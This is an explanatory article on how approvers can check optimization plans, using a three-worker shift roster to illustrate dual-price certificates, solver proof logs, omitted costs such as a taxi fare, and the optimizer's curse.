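# What makes an optimizer's proposed plan checkable by the people who must approve it

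## What an approver has to check in an optimizer's plan

Mathematical optimization is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with choosing the best option from a large set, given a measure of "best" and a list of restrictions. Railways, hospitals, power companies and warehouses use it to draw up schedules, routes and budgets. The software that makes the choice is called an optimizer, or solver. In many organisations, its output takes effect only after an approver, such as a depot manager or a works council, has agreed to it.

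Before an optimizer can run, someone has to write the problem down as a model with decision variables (the quantities the software may set), an objective (the number it should minimize or maximize) and constraints (the rules every acceptable plan must obey). *It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025), an interview study of 15 people who build such models, gives a small example. A factory earns $200 on each colour printer and $70 on each black-and-white one. It can make at most 20 colour and 30 black-and-white printers a day, and at most 35 altogether, because both kinds pass through the same machine. The two daily quantities are the variables, profit is the objective, and the three limits are the constraints. Any plan within the limits is feasible. The optimal plan is the feasible one with the best objective value, here 20 colour and 15 black-and-white printers for a profit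 of $5,050.

### A roster with six possible answers

An even smaller problem shows why the approver's task is difficult. Ana, Ben and Chloe must each take one of three shifts, and each shift needs exactly one person. Their pay depends on who works which shift.

| | Early | Late | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Ben | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Chloe | 60 | 80 | 100 |

Mathematicians call this an assignment problem. The model has nine yes-or-no variables, one for each pairing of the three workers with the three shifts. The objective is the total pay for the chosen pairings. Six constraints require each worker to have exactly one shift and each shift to have exactly one worker, which leaves six possible rosters.

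| Early | Late | Night | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Chloe | 40 + 50 + 100 = 190 |
| Ana | Chloe | Ben | 40 + 80 + 90 = 210 |
| Ben | Ana | Chloe | 50 + 60 + 100 = 210 |
| Chloe | Ana | Ben | 60 + 60 + 90 = 210 |
| Ben | Chloe | Ana | 50 + 80 + 70 = 200 |
| Chloe | Ben | Ana | 60 + 50 + 70 = 180 |

The optimizer returns the bottom row, which puts Ana on nights, Ben on lates and Chloe on earlies, for 180. Last week the team worked the top row, for 190. The planner tells the manager that the new roster saves 10 and asks for a signature.

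The manager has to check whether the plan obeys the stated rules, whether it is as good as claimed, and whether the stated problem includes what matters. Passing one of these checks is not evidence that the plan will pass the others.

An approver can see at a glance whether a small plan obeys the rules, and checking this stays fairly easy as problems grow. *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (Goerigk and Hartisch, 2022) points out that for a very broad class of problems, a computer can quickly check a given plan's feasibility and cost, even where finding the best plan is hard. *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2004) describes a one-day schedule for train drivers that covers 14,678 trips with 965 duties. That is too many to check by eye, but a short program can check whether the schedule obeys the rules.

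A checking program's usefulness depends on which version of the rules it uses. The solver works from a coded model, which may leave out a rule that was in the original description. This has become a practical problem now that language models write the code. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes a system that turns a business user's description into a solver-ready model, and notes that such a model can omit a constraint and still return an optimal solution. The system sends code back for repair when the solver hits an error or finds the problem infeasible or unbounded, but a missing rule may not cause any of these. The check is therefore most useful when someone runs it against the rules as people stated them, separately from the code that produced the plan.

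To confirm that the roster is "as good as claimed", the manager has to check that it costs 180 and that no other roster costs less. The manager can check the first claim by addition, but the second requires knowing something about every other roster. Listing them all is practical when there are six rosters, but not with ten workers and ten shifts, which allow 3,628,800. At that size, the manager needs a mathematical proof instead of a list.

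Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use a maze to illustrate the difference between checking that a solution works and checking that it is the best one. A highlighted path lets a reader verify that a route to an exit exists, because anyone can trace it. But if the maze has three exits, one highlighted path does little to show which is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would be enough, though the reader would still have to trust that each path is the shortest to its exit.

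Approvers should know that a solver's "optimal" label applies only to the program the solver received. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on writing optimization programs for 561 tasks. The solver reported an optimal result for 4,602 of the programs, but 338 of these (7.3%) returned wrong values because they misrepresented the task.

The approver still has to check whether the stated problem includes what matters, and here it leaves out a taxi fare. No bus runs after the night shift, and only Ana has no car, so if she works nights, the firm owes her a taxi home, which costs 30. This raises the roster's cost from 180 to 210, and that of the other roster with Ana on nights from 200 to 230. Last week's roster still costs 190, so it is now the cheapest of the six by 20.

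The planner's sheet was accurate. The roster obeyed every stated rule, the sum was right, and no roster had lower pay. Reading the sheet more carefully would not have helped, because it did not include the fare.

Automated testing has the same limitation. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test a model by changing one number from the problem description, solving again, and checking whether the answer moves in the right direction. A bigger budget can never make the best plan worse, so if raising a budget from 200 to 401 increases the cost from 3,540 to 3,890, the model is faulty. Their tests flagged none of the faithful models and caught 56.1% of the core formulation errors, which is impressive for a method that needs no answer key. But each test starts from something in the description, so the tests can't detect a missing fare that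 nobody wrote down.

### Where hidden costs come from

A hidden cost is a harm or expense that a plan causes but its presentation doesn't show. Ana's taxi is the simplest kind, a cost left out of the model. Model builders seem to regard such omissions as normal. "99% of the time, something was not included in the model," one transport analyst told Lawless and colleagues. The 99% is a figure of speech, but the analyst also described what usually happens. The customer looks at the plan, objects that it can't be done, and mentions a restriction for the first time.

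To improve punctuality, managers at Netherlands Railways adopted rules that kept drivers and conductors on fewer routes. The crew-scheduling software produced duties that followed those rules, but staff found the work monotonous and went on strike for several days in 2001. According to Abbink and colleagues, the model had no measure of repetition within a duty until the alternative rules that ended the conflict added one.

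Some omissions are harder to repair because people struggle to quantify what is missing. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), a paper on power grids, gives political favour as an example and proposes showing decision-makers several near-optimal plans instead of one. It adds that the cost differences between such plans can be much smaller than the uncertainty in the problem's definition. The roster fits that description, since the planner's saving of 10 was a third of the taxi fare.

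The model can also include a cost at the wrong value. If the planner had remembered the taxi but guessed 5 for the fare, the optimizer would still have put Ana on nights, at an apparent cost of 185. Optimization makes such errors worse, because a search for the lowest estimated cost favours options whose estimates are too low. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how far a predicted gain can exceed the real one. The paper simulates the placement of refugees in cities, a task for which several countries already use algorithms. By design, no placement policy in the simulation could raise expected employment above that of random assignment. Yet the usual method, which uses a predictive model to estimate how people would have fared elsewhere, reported gains of around 60%. Published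 estimates for real refugee matching, which range from 22% to 75%, rely on the same method. The real gains may not be zero, and one of the research teams has since produced new estimates without that method. But an approver who sees only a promised improvement of 60% cannot tell whether it is real or an artefact of the method.

The third source is a burden hidden in a total. The model includes it at the correct value, but the presentation adds it to everything else. Under the 2001 rules at Netherlands Railways, the crew depot in The Hague did all the work on the line through Zoetermeer, which was notorious for aggressive passengers. Somebody had to staff those trains under any schedule, but the number of duties across the whole network, which is mainly what the software minimizes, does not show that one depot staffs them all. This is easy to fix because the planner already has the figures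 and only has to break them down by depot. Fixing a wrong estimate requires new data, and fixing an omission requires somebody who knows what was left out.

### Checkable, explainable, interpretable, acceptable

Approvers often ask for a plan they can understand, which may mean any of four things. A plan is checkable if its presentation lets a given approver, with given time and knowledge, accept it when it is good and reject it when it is bad. The same presentation can therefore be checkable for one approver and not for another. The sheet with six rosters may be enough for a shift manager who knows how Ana gets home, while a distant head office could study it for a week and overlook the taxi.

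A plan is explainable if someone can justify it after the fact in terms its audience follows. Goerigk and Hartisch separate this from interpretability, which requires a rule simple enough that people can work out the plan from the situation before they see it. They admit that both definitions depend heavily on what counts as "easily comprehensible". For someone who can carry out the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for linear problems, the solver is already interpretable. *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (2023) suggests that the field neglected explanation for so long because its experts found their own models transparent.

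Explanations can fail to make a plan checkable, and decent evidence suggests they usually do. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 published comparisons in which an AI system gave a person advice and explained it, mostly on prediction and classification tasks. In five, the explanation let the person verify the answer, and in all five the pair did better than either the person or the system alone. In the other 24, most explanations described how the system had reached its answer. Of these 24, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, advice with a confidence score and no explanation did just as well. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the outcomes were published, so the clean split deserves some caution. The mechanism is still believable, because a highlighted phrase in a film review may be exactly what led a classifier to label the review positive even if the label is wrong.

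The solver's own diagnostics are not a safe substitute for checking the plan. Solvers can report which constraints limit the plan and how much loosening one of them would improve the result. In *pyoptexplain*, a software library for such reports, Fellahi (2026) found that the same request about the same problem can produce an error in one solver and a meaningless zero in another, and that solvers can return different values.

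A plan can also be checkable without an explanation. The table of six totals proves that 180 is the lowest pay available, but it doesn't explain why Ana should work nights.

One interpretable plan comes from a rule that workers choose in alphabetical order and each takes the cheapest shift still open. Ana gets the early shift, Ben the late and Chloe the night, which is also last week's roster. All three can predict the result without a computer. But the rule doesn't show whether 190 is a good price, and its roster has a lower true cost than the optimizer's only by luck, because the rule ignores buses. Chloe may also object to a rule that puts her last every week.

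Her views concern whether the plan is acceptable, meaning that the people who must carry it out or live with it will go along. They may go along for bad reasons. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which just adding an explanation made people trust a recommendation more, whether or not the recommendation was correct. A plan can also meet its stated rules and still be unacceptable. At Netherlands Railways, the unions had helped prepare the 2001 rules, and no obstacles seemed to remain until staff saw the details.

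### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, which no experiment can do, but it can't show whether those assumptions are the right ones, such as whether they should include the bus timetable. Computational experiments can measure trade-offs, such as how much worse a simpler plan performs on a given set of test problems. They can also use simulations where the researcher already knows the right answer. Bastani and colleagues could call a 60% gain spurious only because they had built a simulation in which nothing could improve the outcome.

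Neither method involves anyone looking at a plan, but experiments with people do. A researcher plants a fault in the plan and counts who finds it. These experiments only cover faults the researcher could think of, and participants may lack a real approver's local knowledge. Training experiments with AI models test whether a system can learn to give answers that a weaker checker can judge. That checker is often a smaller model used in place of a person, so applying the results to human approvers is an extrapolation.

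Real organisations are the place to look for drawbacks that no one, including researchers, had thought of, but they rarely allow a clean comparison. After Netherlands Railways replaced its unpopular rules, punctuality rose from about 80% to about 85%, but Abbink and colleagues attribute part of the rise to more reliable trains and better-maintained track.

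## What a mathematical proof can and cannot show an approver

The manager who has to sign the roster for Ana, Ben and Chloe can confirm that 180 is the lowest possible pay without looking at the other five rosters. The planner supplies six numbers for this check: a price for each worker (30 for Ana, 50 for Ben, 60 for Chloe) and a price for each shift (0 for early, 0 for late, 40 for night). For each of the nine pairings of worker and shift, the manager checks that the two prices add up to no more than the pay for that pairing.

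| | Early (0) | Late (0) | Night (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (30) | 30, pay 40 | 30, pay 60 | 70, pay 70 |
| Ben (50) | 50, pay 50 | 50, pay 50 | 90, pay 90 |
| Chloe (60) | 60, pay 60 | 60, pay 80 | 100, pay 100 |

Every roster uses each worker and each shift once, so its three pairings together include each of the six prices once. Its total pay therefore can't be lower than the sum of the prices, which is 180. The optimizer's roster costs exactly 180, so no roster is cheaper.

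Mathematicians call prices like these a dual solution. They are also a certificate, which is extra information that lets someone confirm a claim about a plan without solving the problem again. The manager doesn't have to trust the planner or ask how the planner found the prices, because if one were wrong, either one of the nine checks would fail or the sum would fall short of 180.

The table also shows the cost of departing from the plan. Ana's early shift costs 10 more than the sum of its two prices, her late shift 30 more, and Chloe's late shift 20 more. The other six pairings cost exactly the sum of their prices. A roster costs 180 plus the differences for its pairings, so last week's roster, which had Ana on earlies, costs 190.

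For n workers and n shifts, the manager makes n² comparisons and adds up 2n prices, while a full list would contain n! rosters. Ten workers require 100 comparisons, compared with 3,628,800 rosters in the full list, and twenty require 400, compared with more than two quintillion.

*Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns a certificate with every answer, which the user can check by hand or with a program. In a lecture with the same title, Mehlhorn uses the example of colouring a network with two colours. A supervisor faces the same problem when splitting staff into two teams so that no two people who have quarrelled end up together. The certificate is the split itself if one exists, and otherwise a ring of quarrels with an odd number of people in it, such as Ana with Ben, Ben with Chloe and Chloe with Ana. Neighbours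 in the ring have to be on different teams, so the teams would have to alternate all the way round, which is impossible with an odd number of people.

In another talk under that title, Mehlhorn points out that users don't need to understand why a certificate always exists. They only need to see why the one in front of them proves the claim. A manager who knows school arithmetic can therefore check the roster result, even though understanding the general theory takes a university course.

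That theory concerns linear programs, problems whose objective and constraints are weighted sums and whose variables may take fractional values. Multiplying the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them up gives a bound on the objective. By the duality theorem, if an optimal plan exists, some choice of multipliers gives a bound equal to its value. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) gives the example of minimizing 2x + y when 5x − y is at least 2 and 3x − 2y is at most 1. Subtracting the second constraint from the first shows that 2x + y is at least 1. Any plan that achieves 1, such as x = 3/7 and y = 1/7, is therefore optimal.

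The theorem does not directly cover the roster because it allows fractional shifts, and the roster must use whole ones. But as Fellahi notes, the constraints in assignment problems already lead to whole-number solutions, so allowing fractional shifts would not make the best roster any cheaper.

### When prices stop short of the optimum

In most scheduling problems, prices alone cannot prove that a plan is the cheapest. Fellahi gives an example in which a factory must assign five tasks to three production lines with limited capacity. The cheapest plan costs 43, but the cost would fall to 41.5 if tasks could be split between lines. No set of prices can prove a lower bound above 41.5, which leaves a gap of 1.5 between the bound and the plan's cost.

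The optimality gap, here about 3.5%, is the difference between the cost of the best plan found and the best proven lower bound. Solvers that run out of time usually return a plan with its gap, and for many approvers that is enough. A gap of 3.5% means that more searching could save at most 3.5%, which may be less than the error in the cost figures. But the solver could have computed the bound incorrectly, so the bound needs a certificate as much as a claim of optimality does.

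Solvers close the gap with branch and bound. The solver picks a variable with a fractional value, say half of a task on line A, and splits the problem into one case where the whole task goes to line A and another where none of it does. It computes a new bound for each case and drops any case that can't beat the best plan found so far. When no cases are left, the best plan found is optimal. The proof is the full record of the cases, and that record can be enormous.

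Cheung and colleagues designed a file format for such records, called VIPR, and illustrate it with three rules for two whole numbers:

- 2x + 3y must be at least 1.
- 3x − 4y must be at most 2.
- −x + 6y must be at most 3.

No whole numbers satisfy all three rules, although some fractions do. Suppose x is 0 or less. If y is also 0 or less, then 2x + 3y is too small, and if y is 1 or more, then −x + 6y is at least 6, which is too large. Now suppose x is 1 or more. By the rule on 3x − 4y, y must be at least 1/4, and since y is a whole number, it must be at least 1. But adding that rule to three times the rule on −x + 6y gives 14y ≤ 11, so y is less than 1. The certificate sets out this argument in eleven lines, each with a reason that a program can check by arithmetic.

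The format allows only three kinds of step: adding up multiples of constraints, rounding, and splitting into cases that a later line must merge again. This simplicity lets a program much simpler than the solver check each answer. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) explains that certifying each answer this way is more realistic than proving the whole solver correct, because solvers are too large and complex.

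Producing and checking certificates takes time and disk space. Cheung and colleagues tested a solver on 107 problems from the literature, with limits of one hour and 10 GB per certificate. The ordinary version solved 77 problems. The certificate-writing version solved 53, partly because it could use only some of the solver's bounding methods. On the 39 easier problems that both versions solved, the average solving time rose from 23 to 48 seconds, and checking took about 12 seconds. The average certificate was 77 MB, or 34 MB after a program removed unnecessary lines. One certificate shrank from 10 GB to 8 kB, so the raw file size does not reliably show how much proof a problem needs.

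*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a later release of the same solver, which offers these certificates as an option. The format still can't express presolving, in which the solver simplifies the problem before searching. The optimality certificate therefore covers only the simplified problem, and a separate one confirms that the final plan is feasible for the original. If presolving wrongly removed a better plan, neither certificate would show the error.

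For problems with yes-or-no variables, a newer proof format called VeriPB covers a wide range of solving techniques. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, by Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, cites the need for such proofs because even mature solvers sometimes return plans that break the constraints or wrongly claim that a plan is optimal. Their solvers log each inference as they run. One program then fills in the missing detail, and a second, formally verified program checks the completed proof. The whole check can finish within 20 times the solving time, orders of magnitude faster than in earlier work. That is manageable for a roster that takes a minute to solve, but checking a timetable that takes eight hours to solve could take most of a week.

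*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) applies the same kind of log to AI planners, which choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The certificate describes a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every action within a cost limit, and rules out reaching the goal for less than the plan's cost. A checker confirms all three claims in time that grows only moderately with the size of the certificate.

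Certificates remain rare outside the fields that developed them. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) describes the search for the smallest circuit that performs one step of AES, a standard encryption method. Since 2001, nine published results have cut the count from 108 logic gates to 88, the last with the help of OpenAI's models. Anyone can check that the 88-gate circuit works by running it. But nobody has published a lower bound for this circuit. Simple counting shows only that it needs at least 32 gates, so nobody knows whether 88 is close to the minimum.

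Pandey then rechecked 121 optimality results for smaller circuits, all of which had relied on a solver's unchecked answer. Simple counting settled ten, and an independent checker verified proofs for the other 111. The median proof was 1.1 MB, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. No result turned out to be wrong. This is reassuring about solvers, but it doesn't show that certificates are unnecessary, since, as Pandey argues, nobody could have known the results were right without checking them.

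### Proving that no plan exists

Sometimes the optimizer reports that no feasible plan exists, and the approver has to decide whether to believe it and what to give up. The usual evidence is an irreducible inconsistent subsystem, which is a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, though dropping any one makes the rest compatible.

Suppose the manager has promised the early shift to both Ana and Ben. Those two promises conflict with the rule that each shift needs exactly one person. An approver can see the problem in seconds, even if the full model has thousands of other constraints. Fellahi dates the formal treatment of such sets of conflicting constraints to 1991 work by Chinneck and Dravnieks, and two widely used commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, can now produce them.

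"Smallest" here means only that every constraint in the set is necessary for the conflict. The problem may contain other conflicts, including smaller ones. If the manager had also promised all three workers that they would never work nights, breaking the promise to Ben would still leave no possible roster. A conflicting set also doesn't show which promise to break, since that depends on how much each one matters to the people involved.

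A small set can still be hard to understand. The three rules for x and y form a smallest conflicting set, because whole numbers can satisfy any two of them. Few people would spot the conflict by reading the rules side by side, so for a set like this the approver needs the eleven-line proof as well as the list.

### Why some proofs have to be long

Computer scientists have a general reason to doubt that any format can keep every optimality proof short. Suppose the question is whether some plan costs less than a given amount. If the answer is yes, one such plan proves it. If the answer is no, the proof has to rule out every plan. Questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs form a class called NP, and those whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP. Here "short" means that the proof's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

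The roster question belongs to both NP and coNP, because a cheap enough roster proves a "yes" answer and a set of prices can prove a "no". Many routing and crew-scheduling questions are among the hardest in NP, meaning that every other question in NP can be translated into them. If any one of these hardest questions had short proofs for all its "no" answers, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes are different, though nobody has proved it. Cheung and colleagues therefore warn that short certificates for integer problems "may not even exist".

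This argument concerns the worst cases, and a planner's particular problem may be much easier. Cheung and colleagues cite a certificate, published in 2009, that a tour of 85,900 cities is optimal, even though theory classes the travelling-salesman problem as hard.

The length of a proof also depends on which steps the format allows. A person can see by counting that eleven workers can't each have one of ten shifts to themselves. But many solvers for logical problems write proofs with a rule called resolution, which combines "or" statements and provides no direct way to count. *PBLean* (2026) cites the classic result that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of workers, whereas formats that can add inequalities, such as VeriPB, allow short proofs. A huge proof file may therefore be due more to a poor choice of format than to a difficult plan.

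### Proofs that only a machine can read

A certificate can be short and correct but still not help the person who has to decide. *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* argues that certificates are usually as hard to understand as the plan itself and so can't serve as explanations. It gives a few exceptions. If a buyer must choose the ten cheapest of fifty suppliers, the tenth-lowest price is enough to prove the choice is right, since every chosen supplier is at or below it and every rejected one is at or above it. If an engineer wants to send as much water as possible through a network of pipes, the certificate is a bottleneck, a set of already full pipes that all the water must pass through.

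The roster's prices are easy to check but easy to misread. The planner could subtract 10 from every worker's price and add 10 to every shift's price, and the new prices would prove the same thing, so the prices don't show that Ana is "worth" 30 and Chloe 60. Fellahi found a similar ambiguity in a standard test problem with 27 constraints, where three solvers agreed on the optimal value but attached their prices to different constraints. All three sets of prices were valid, but a manager who used one to decide which rule to relax could choose a rule that makes no difference.

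An approver given a 34 MB certificate would in practice rely on a program to check it. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) notes that a person could in theory check a VIPR certificate by hand, though this may be impractical for large ones. The approver then trusts the checking program instead of the solver. This is still a gain, because the checker is far simpler and someone outside the planning department can write or run it. A works council could hire its own expert to check the company's claim that no cheaper schedule exists, but the council would not learn from the certificate why a particular driver has to work on Sundays.

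### A valid proof about the wrong problem

When the manager remembers Ana's taxi, the fare of 30 is added to her night pay. The planner's six prices still prove that no roster costs less than 180, but every roster now costs more than that. Raising Ana's price from 30 to 40 lifts the bound to 190 and still passes all nine checks, which proves that last week's roster is now the cheapest. Both proofs are valid, but they concern different problems, and the arithmetic can't show which problem the firm has.

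Software can cause the same mismatch. *A Safe Computational Framework* warns that a VIPR certificate covers only the problem written in its own file, which may differ from the intended one because of a programming error. The paper describes a tool that compares the two. The tool can catch a mistake in copying the model, but not a cost missing from both versions.

These errors probably deserve more of an approver's time than solver errors. Pandey found no false results among 121, while 7.3% of the supposedly optimal programs in Li, Huang and colleagues' experiment with language models misrepresented the task. The two settings are very different, but a certificate would have confirmed the solver's answer to each of those faulty programs.

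When the model leaves something out, the optimizer may not only fail to count it but also make it worse in order to improve the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a strong version of this. They describe the world as a list of attributes and assume a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, raising one attribute means lowering another. The optimizer's objective covers only some of the attributes. If the optimizer reaches a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

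The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the objective counts money saved but not rest between shifts, and that rest is still above its minimum in the final state. Cutting rest slightly would free resources to save more money. That would improve the objective, so the state wasn't final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which continued optimization pushes the person's utility below any given level. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the second condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. This holds, for example, under certain forms of diminishing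 returns.

They illustrate the result with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same eventually happens if the objective contains any other pair of these attributes.

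Ordinary schedules only partly meet these conditions. The theorem concerns continuous optimization without a stopping point, while a roster comes from a finite list. The optimizer's plan gives Ana's taxi its worst value, but only because of the pay rates. If her night shift paid 85 instead of 70, the result would be last week's roster, which avoids the taxi even though the optimizer has no information about it. The theorem also assumes that every omitted attribute competes with the objective for resources. If preserving an attribute takes no resources from the objective, worsening it doesn't improve the objective, though the optimizer may still worsen it by chance.

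It also helps to set a minimum for each attribute. For example, a legal minimum of eleven hours between shifts limits how much rest workers can lose, even if nobody has put a value on rest. Such minimums are easy to add, but they only work for harms that somebody has thought of.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, one of which is to require the optimizer to leave unchanged every attribute the objective omits. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided the objective values the listed attributes correctly. A planner could approximate this by limiting how far a new roster may depart from last week's. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

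Their other remedy is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement as long as the optimizer doesn't waste resources and the world changes slowly enough for the person to react. If the optimizer can waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Under further assumptions, combining both remedies can lead to the best possible outcome. Regular approval of plans resembles regular revision of the objective, since a manager who rejects a roster over a taxi fare is in effect revising the objective. But the manager has to see how each plan affects attributes outside the objective, and the planner's sheet did not show this.

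### The optimizer's curse

Even if the model includes every cost, some of its figures will be estimates, and the plan with the lowest estimate tends to cost more than estimated, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose ten plans each truly cost 100, and the planner estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 10. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 84.6 on average, so the chosen plan will cost about 15.4 more than the approver expects.

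Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse. The shortfall grows with the number of plans, but more and more slowly.

| Plans compared, all truly costing 100 | Average of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 94.4 |
| 3 | 91.5 |
| 5 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 84.6 |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof that, stated in terms of costs, shows the chosen plan's estimate is, on average, either correct or too low. The proof requires only that each estimate be right on average. The chosen plan has the lowest estimate, so its estimate is no higher than the truly cheapest plan's, and its true cost is no lower. The chosen plan's estimate minus its true cost is therefore never more than the same difference for the truly cheapest plan, which averages zero.

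*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the choice itself need not be bad, since all ten plans in the example are equally good. The harm comes when the approver compares the estimate with something more certain. If the current plan is known to cost 95, an estimate of 84.6 seems to justify switching, and the firm ends up paying 100.

A proof of optimality does not protect an approver from errors in the cost estimates. It proves only that no other plan has a lower estimated cost. An optimizer that searches every plan will find the lowest estimate, even if it is low only because of an error. A planner who compares three sensible options is less exposed to such errors.

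The size of the effect depends on the plans. Ten equally good plans with independent errors are close to the worst case. Rosters based on the same table of pay rates share many errors, and an error that affects all plans equally can't change which one looks cheapest. The effect also shrinks when the plans' true costs differ, because the plan that looks cheapest is then more likely to be the cheapest.

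The underestimate shrinks less than Smith and Winkler first reported, however. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a set of figures that contained an error. If three plans truly cost 90, 100 and 110 and the errors in the cost estimates have a standard deviation of 10, the planner picks the truly cheapest plan 73% of the time. The original paper put the average underestimate at 2.2, but the correct figure is 5.4.

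Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian statistics to move each estimate towards what the planner would have expected beforehand. Suppose the planner believes that the true costs of plans vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the same as that of the estimation error. The adjusted figure then lies halfway between 100 and the estimate, so 84.6 becomes 92.3. If this belief is correct, the curse disappears. In the example the belief is wrong, because all ten plans cost the same, and 92.3 is still 7.7 too low.

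Ben-Haim objects that planners may have no good source for such beliefs. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) uses simulations to measure what happens when the beliefs are wrong. Full adjustment performs best when the assumed average is right, and gets worse as the true average moves away from it. A hybrid method loses some accuracy when the assumed average is right but performs much better when it is wrong.

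Ben-Haim suggests choosing the plan that stays acceptable under the largest estimation error. Suppose the budget is 110, and one plan has an estimated cost of 85 with a typical error of 20, while a second has an estimated cost of 92 with a typical error of 10. The first goes over budget if its cost is more than 1.25 typical errors above the estimate, while the second can withstand 1.8, so by this rule the manager should choose the second. The method doesn't need a full set of probabilities, but somebody still has to judge how large the errors could be relative to one another.

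Another common precaution is to choose the plan with one half of the data and evaluate it with the other. This works if the errors are random, but Bastani and colleagues show that it can fail when the estimates come from a predictive model with systematic errors, because models trained on the two halves may make the same mistakes. They give one example in which the model is too simple and another in which a standard technique for preventing overfitting pulls its predictions in the wrong direction. The problem is widespread, as all but two of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that they collected from *Management Science* relied on a predictive model to evaluate the proposed policy.

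Their preferred alternative, where it is possible, uses only past cases where the decision matched what the new policy would have chosen, and gives more weight to cases where a match was unlikely. This avoids having to predict what would have happened otherwise, but it requires that chance played a known part in the past decisions, and the results become very uncertain when there are many options and few matches. Few firms have assigned shifts at random, so an approver who wants this kind of evidence may have to create it, for example by trying the new roster at a few randomly chosen depots and comparing the actual bills.

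## How much cost a simpler or more familiar plan adds

A manager who doesn't trust the optimizer's roster can keep last week's, with Ana on earlies, Ben on lates and Chloe on nights. Everyone already knows how that roster works in practice. It costs 190, which is 10, or 5.6%, more than the optimal cost of 180.

The price of checkability is the percentage that a simpler or more familiar plan adds to the optimal cost. To calculate it, a planner finds the cheapest plan that meets a given requirement for simplicity or familiarity, subtracts the optimal cost from that plan's cost, and divides the difference by the optimal cost. The result depends heavily on the requirement. If the manager accepts any roster that moves at most two workers, the price is zero, because the optimizer's roster only swaps Ana and Chloe.

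The calculation includes only the costs in the model. When the manager adds Ana's taxi fare, last week's roster is 20 cheaper than the optimizer's, although it had appeared to be 5.6% more expensive. This could happen elsewhere, because an optimizer can often improve its objective by worsening something the objective omits.

### Plans that resemble earlier ones

*A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* proposes making familiarity a second objective alongside cost. The planner needs a record of past situations, the plan used in each, and a score between −1 and 1 for how good people consider that plan. For a new situation, the software looks up the most similar past cases and minimizes

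α × cost + (1 − α) × (the sum, over those cases, of weight × distance from the plan used then).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much cost matters compared with familiarity. Each case's weight is its score divided by 1 + β × the distance between its situation and the new one, so closer cases count for more, and a larger β increases this effect. A negative score pushes the new plan away from the old one. The planner can then justify the result by pointing to similar situations where people acted similarly.

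Someone has to choose which features of situations and plans to compare. For packing a suitcase, the paper suggests describing the situation by trip length and weather forecast, and the plan by the number of shoes or snacks.

For the roster, suppose last week is the only past case and distance means the number of workers who change shift. The manager then only has to decide how much extra pay, p, is worth accepting to avoid moving one worker. The optimizer's roster scores 180 + 2p and last week's scores 190, so the optimizer's roster has the lower score if p is below 5, and last week's does if p is above 5. None of the other four rosters has the lowest score at any positive p.

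The choice of features also affects how hard the problem is to solve. If the software compares plans by which elements they share, it can build the comparison into the costs. On the roster, it would add p to the pay for every pairing that differs from last week's. This gives another assignment problem, so six prices can still prove that the answer is optimal. The paper proves more generally that a fast method that solves the original problem whatever the costs also solves the version with this kind of comparison.

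Finding a plan can be much harder when plans are compared by a single total. Suppose each item has a weight, and last year's plan used items that made up half the total weight available. Finding a new plan with the same total means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, a well-known hard problem. This is hard even with only one past case and no costs. Route planning on a map with loops also becomes hard in the worst case, even if the software compares only whether two routes use one particular road. The solver still needed at most a few seconds per route on a real map of Chicago.

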